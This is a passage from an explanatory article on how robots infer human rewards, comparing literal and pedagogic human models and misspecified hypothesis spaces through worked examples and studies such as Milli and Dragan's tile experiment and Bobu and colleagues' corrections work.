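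$$U(H_0,R_1) \le U(H_0,R_0) \le U(H_1,R_0) \le U(H_1,R_1)$$

The first step holds because R₀ is the best robot for the literal person. The second holds because the teacher does at least as well as the literal person when the robot is R₀, which doesn't require the teacher to be perfect. The third holds because R₁ is the best robot for the teacher.

The original lawn example, with equal routes and no careless mistakes, shows the ranking in numbers. Suppose the grass is fine to walk on half the time, and each robot estimates the probability that it is fine after seeing one walk. The penalty is the squared difference between that probability and the truth (1 if the grass is fine, 0 if it isn't). After a grass walk, both robots assign 100%. After a pavement walk, the literal robot assigns 33%, while the pedagogic robot assigns 0% because a teacher would have used the grass if it were fine.

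| Average penalty | Literal robot | Pedagogic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.06 | 0 |
| Literal person | 0.17 | 0.25 |

The literal robot draws too weak a conclusion when a teacher walks on the pavement, and the pedagogic robot draws too strong a conclusion when a literal person does.

This proof is weaker support for literal robots than it appears. It compares two mismatches with different people, and the literal robot does better partly because its partner is more helpful. A designer can't choose the partner, so she needs to know how much each assumption loses with each kind of person, and the proof sets no limit on those losses. In the table, the pedagogic robot has the lower average penalty when more than 60% of people are teachers.

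### What happened with real teachers

Milli and Dragan then had both robots use the colored-tile demonstrations to guess which of the eight reward functions was the true one. As the proof predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse when people were just playing than the literal robot did when the experimenters had asked people to teach.

Surprisingly, the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot with people who were teaching. The difference was not statistically significant, so it is safer to conclude only that the literal robot did no worse. With simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, the pedagogic robot did better, as expected. Real teachers must therefore differ from the model in some way that hurts the pedagogic robot more than the literal robot.

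Some of the people asked to teach may not have been teaching much. When Milli and Dragan checked which model described each person better, the literal model fit better for 89.7% of the people who were just playing, but the teaching model fit better for only 70.0% of those asked to teach. A better fit to the teaching model was therefore about 6.8 times as common among people asked to teach as among those just playing. That would be useful evidence of teaching, but the comparison used the true rewards, which an observer usually doesn't have.

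When Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which only 70% followed the teaching model, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. They also tried a model in which a person chooses at each step whether to teach or act literally. An equal mixture fit the teaching group best overall, although individuals varied a lot. A mixture with 1% of one model and 99% of the other still fit far better than either model alone, probably because mistakes have very low probability under both models, so a single odd step greatly worsens a pure model's fit.

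Mixed strategies explain only part of the result. They lower the pedagogic robot's performance by about ten percentage points, which would still leave it ahead of the literal robot. Milli and Dragan conclude that people also depart from the teaching model in ways that nobody has identified, and that these departures are the better reason to prefer a literal robot.

But the literal assumption can also cause errors. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports that treating people as literal can badly impair inference when they are irrational in some other way. For example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because she doesn't look far enough ahead to notice a better one. A robot that assumes she compared the two will conclude that she values the nearby reward nearly as much as the better one. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines robots that are wrong about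 which options a person had. In the most extreme case, her choice is the worst, under her true reward, of the options the robot thinks she had, so the robot's beliefs shift strongly toward the opposite reward.

### A case for the pedagogic robot

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) answer Milli and Dragan with an example in which a literal robot leaves a person no way to get what she wants. She and the robot take turns adding blocks to a tower of two blocks. One target shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

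Suppose the robot starts out 20% sure she wants the first shape, with both blocks at the side. If she places her block at the side, a literal robot reasons that she would always do so for the first shape and half the time for the second. Its belief in the first shape rises only to 33%, so it puts the last block on top. Assuming she is more rational doesn't help, because placing a block at the side is equally efficient for both shapes. If she starts on top instead, she spoils the first shape.

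A pedagogic robot expects that someone who wants the second shape will start on top to avoid confusion. It therefore takes a block at the side as a clear sign that the person wants the first shape, whatever it believed beforehand. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that this makes the robot easier to control, even if its model of people is inaccurate.

The idea was tested only in simulation, and the pedagogic robot was not paired with a literal person. In that pairing, a literal person who wanted the second shape would start at the side half the time, and the robot would then build the wrong shape.

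| Chance of building the right shape | Literal robot | Pedagogic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 80% | 100% |
| Literal person | 80% | 60% |

These figures agree with Milli and Dragan's ranking. Here the pedagogic robot gains as much with a teacher as it loses with a literal person, so the better choice depends on which kind of person is more common. If the robot started out only 1% sure of the first shape, the pedagogic assumption would gain one percentage point with a teacher and lose about 49 with a literal person. A person can always steer the pedagogic robot, but only if she knows how it will interpret her first block.

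The paper's main result also applies only when the teacher can signal without doing the task less well. It covers a teacher who chooses between two equally good moves, but not one who takes a detour to signal.

### Predicting behavior and inferring rewards

Milli and Dragan gave the pedagogic robot a more accurate model of teachers, the mixture that had fit people's behavior much better, but its guesses about rewards did not improve. They use a small example to show that a model can predict behavior better and still be worse for inferring rewards.

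In lawn terms, suppose a robot has watched nine people. Three are indifferent to grass, and of these, two kept to the pavement and one crossed the lawn once. Six like grass, and of these, two crossed once and four walked in loops. Two models agree that indifferent people keep to the pavement two thirds of the time and otherwise cross once. They disagree about people who like grass:

| People who like grass | Cross once | Walk in loops |
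|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Model 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model 1 matches the six people exactly, and it makes the behavior of all nine four times as probable as model 2 does. For inference, though, only the three people who crossed once matter, since the pavement and the loops each give a person away under both models. With equal starting probabilities, model 1 gives each of the three a 1/2 chance of liking grass. The probability it assigns to the truth about all three is (1/2)³ = 1/8. Model 2 gives each of them a 2/3 chance of liking grass, which is true of two of them, so the result is (1/3)(2/3)² = 4/27. That is about 0.148 against 0.125, so the worse predictor is better at inference. (Milli and Dragan print the last exponent as 3, which would reverse the result, but their own tables give 2.)

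The reason is visible if one splits the score for prediction in two. For a reward function R and behavior x,

$$\log P(x \mid R) = \log P(R \mid x) + \log P(x) - \log P(R)$$

The last term is the same for both models. A model can therefore predict better by improving its estimate of P(x), how common each kind of walk is overall, while its estimate of P(R | x), which the robot needs, gets worse. A teaching model might do well on the tiles because it gives loops a high probability, without being any better at inferring which colors the loops referred to.

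The example depends on a wrong starting probability. Two thirds of the nine people like grass, but the robot assumes half. Model 2 has an error in the opposite direction that happens to offset this. If the robot starts from two thirds, model 1 scores 4/27 (about 0.148) and model 2 scores 16/125 (0.128), so the better predictor is also better at inference. When the starting probabilities are right, no model can beat the true one at inference on average. Milli and Dragan's claim is about models that are wrong somewhere, as all models of people are.

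Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that an arbitrarily small error in the model of a person can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. But their construction changes the person's behavior at exactly the actions in the data, which is unlikely to happen by accident. Reassuringly, they also prove that if the probability of each action responds smoothly enough to the reward, the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most a constant times the average error in the model of the person's behavior.

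Hong and colleagues checked this on a game in which players land a spacecraft, using demonstrations from ten people. As the robot's model of the players moved from near-perfect play toward how these people really played, its estimate of the reward improved steadily. So better models of people usually help. However, Hong and colleagues assume that enough data would single out one reward function, which rules out ties like the one between B and C. They also did not test people who were teaching.

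### When the true reward is not on the list

In both the proof and the tile experiment, the robot's candidate rewards included the true one. Milli and Dragan's results therefore apply to a robot that is wrong about how a person acts, but not to one whose candidates leave out what the person wants.

In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) designed a robot for the second case. A robot arm carries a cup, and a person pushes the arm to show how she wants it to move. Suppose she wants the cup farther from her body, but the robot considers only the cup's height above the table. If her push also lowers the arm a little, an ordinary program concludes that she wants the cup lower.

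Their robot first asks how efficient the push was. It calculates the gentlest push, u\*, that would have changed the listed features by the same amount, and compares this with her actual push, u:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\left(\lVert u\rVert^2 - \lVert u^{*}\rVert^2\right)}$$

Here k is the number of directions in which she can push. Suppose there are two, down and sideways. If she pushes 1 unit down and 0.3 sideways, the score is about 11, so she probably meant to lower the arm. If she instead pushes 3 units sideways with the same downward push, the score is about 0.11, so she probably meant something else. The robot then changes its estimate of her reward only to the extent that the push seems relevant to something on its list.

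Twelve people corrected the arm in four tasks, with and without this method. The method brought the robot significantly closer to the behavior they wanted when the feature they cared about was missing from the list (p = 0.001), but made no significant difference when the feature was on it. People also reported less unintended learning with the method.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to whole demonstrations. The robot estimates the reward and its own confidence together. If none of the rewards it considers explains the demonstration well, it can ask for clarification or ignore the demonstration. The paper does not consider people who act with the robot's response in mind, as a teacher does.

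Such a robot could easily discard a lesson, because a detour made for a learner's benefit is inefficient for every physical goal on the list. Suppose that, on the lawn where the grass route is longer, the robot considers only whether the grass is fine or off limits. It thinks there is an even chance that this list explains her walk, at a temperature of 1. Otherwise, it expects her to take either route with equal probability. After she crosses the grass once to teach the robot that the grass is fine, it is 76% sure that its list doesn't explain her walk, and its belief that the grass is fine rises only from 50% to 58%. A literal robot that didn't doubt its list would have reached 85%.

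Lessons that follow an efficient path, like those in the fruit experiment, would mostly avoid this problem. For other lessons, the robot could add teaching as a third possible explanation. If it gives equal starting probabilities to a literal walker, a teacher with κ at 5 and a walker it can't explain, one crossing raises its belief that the grass is fine to 73%. The robot still allows for unlisted rewards but no longer treats every detour as a sign of one.

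The method also can't recognize a demonstration as teaching when it matches a preference on the robot's list. If the list includes "likes grass", B's crossing fits it well, and the robot has no reason to doubt that explanation. The 2020 study found the same weakness when people moved a cup away from their bodies and the list included distance from a laptop but not distance from a person. Some of their movements also kept the cup away from the laptop, and the robot confidently concluded that they cared about the laptop. It became less confident when it also saw demonstrations that avoided the person but not the laptop.

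### Asking her

A robot that is unsure what someone wants may do better to ask than to guess. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider people who leave something out of a demonstration. If a person moves a cup past a laptop at varying distances, she may not care about the laptop, or she may have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright. Their robot looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, names the one it is unsure about, and asks for more demonstrations that take that feature into account.

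A study with 12 people tested the request. Naming the feature raised the score of the learned reward by 0.021 on a scale from zero to one. Asking for more demonstrations without explanation lowered it by 0.018, and letting people watch the robot's current behavior first lowered it by 0.016. The effect is small but statistically clear. The robot always named the right feature, and people knew all the objectives in advance, so the study measured the value of a good question rather than the robot's ability to find one.

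Asking for another demonstration on the lawn could backfire. If the robot says it is unsure how to handle grass, B will cross again to show that it is fine, and C will cross because she likes it. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) instead proposes using the same kind of diagnosis to ask people to choose between two paths. The robot could ask the person which route she would prefer for her own walk home, with the grass route one unit longer. C should choose the grass and B the pavement, provided that B doesn't treat her answer as another lesson. If the robot will plan only one walk, the question is worth asking as long as answering takes her less than 0.6 units of effort.
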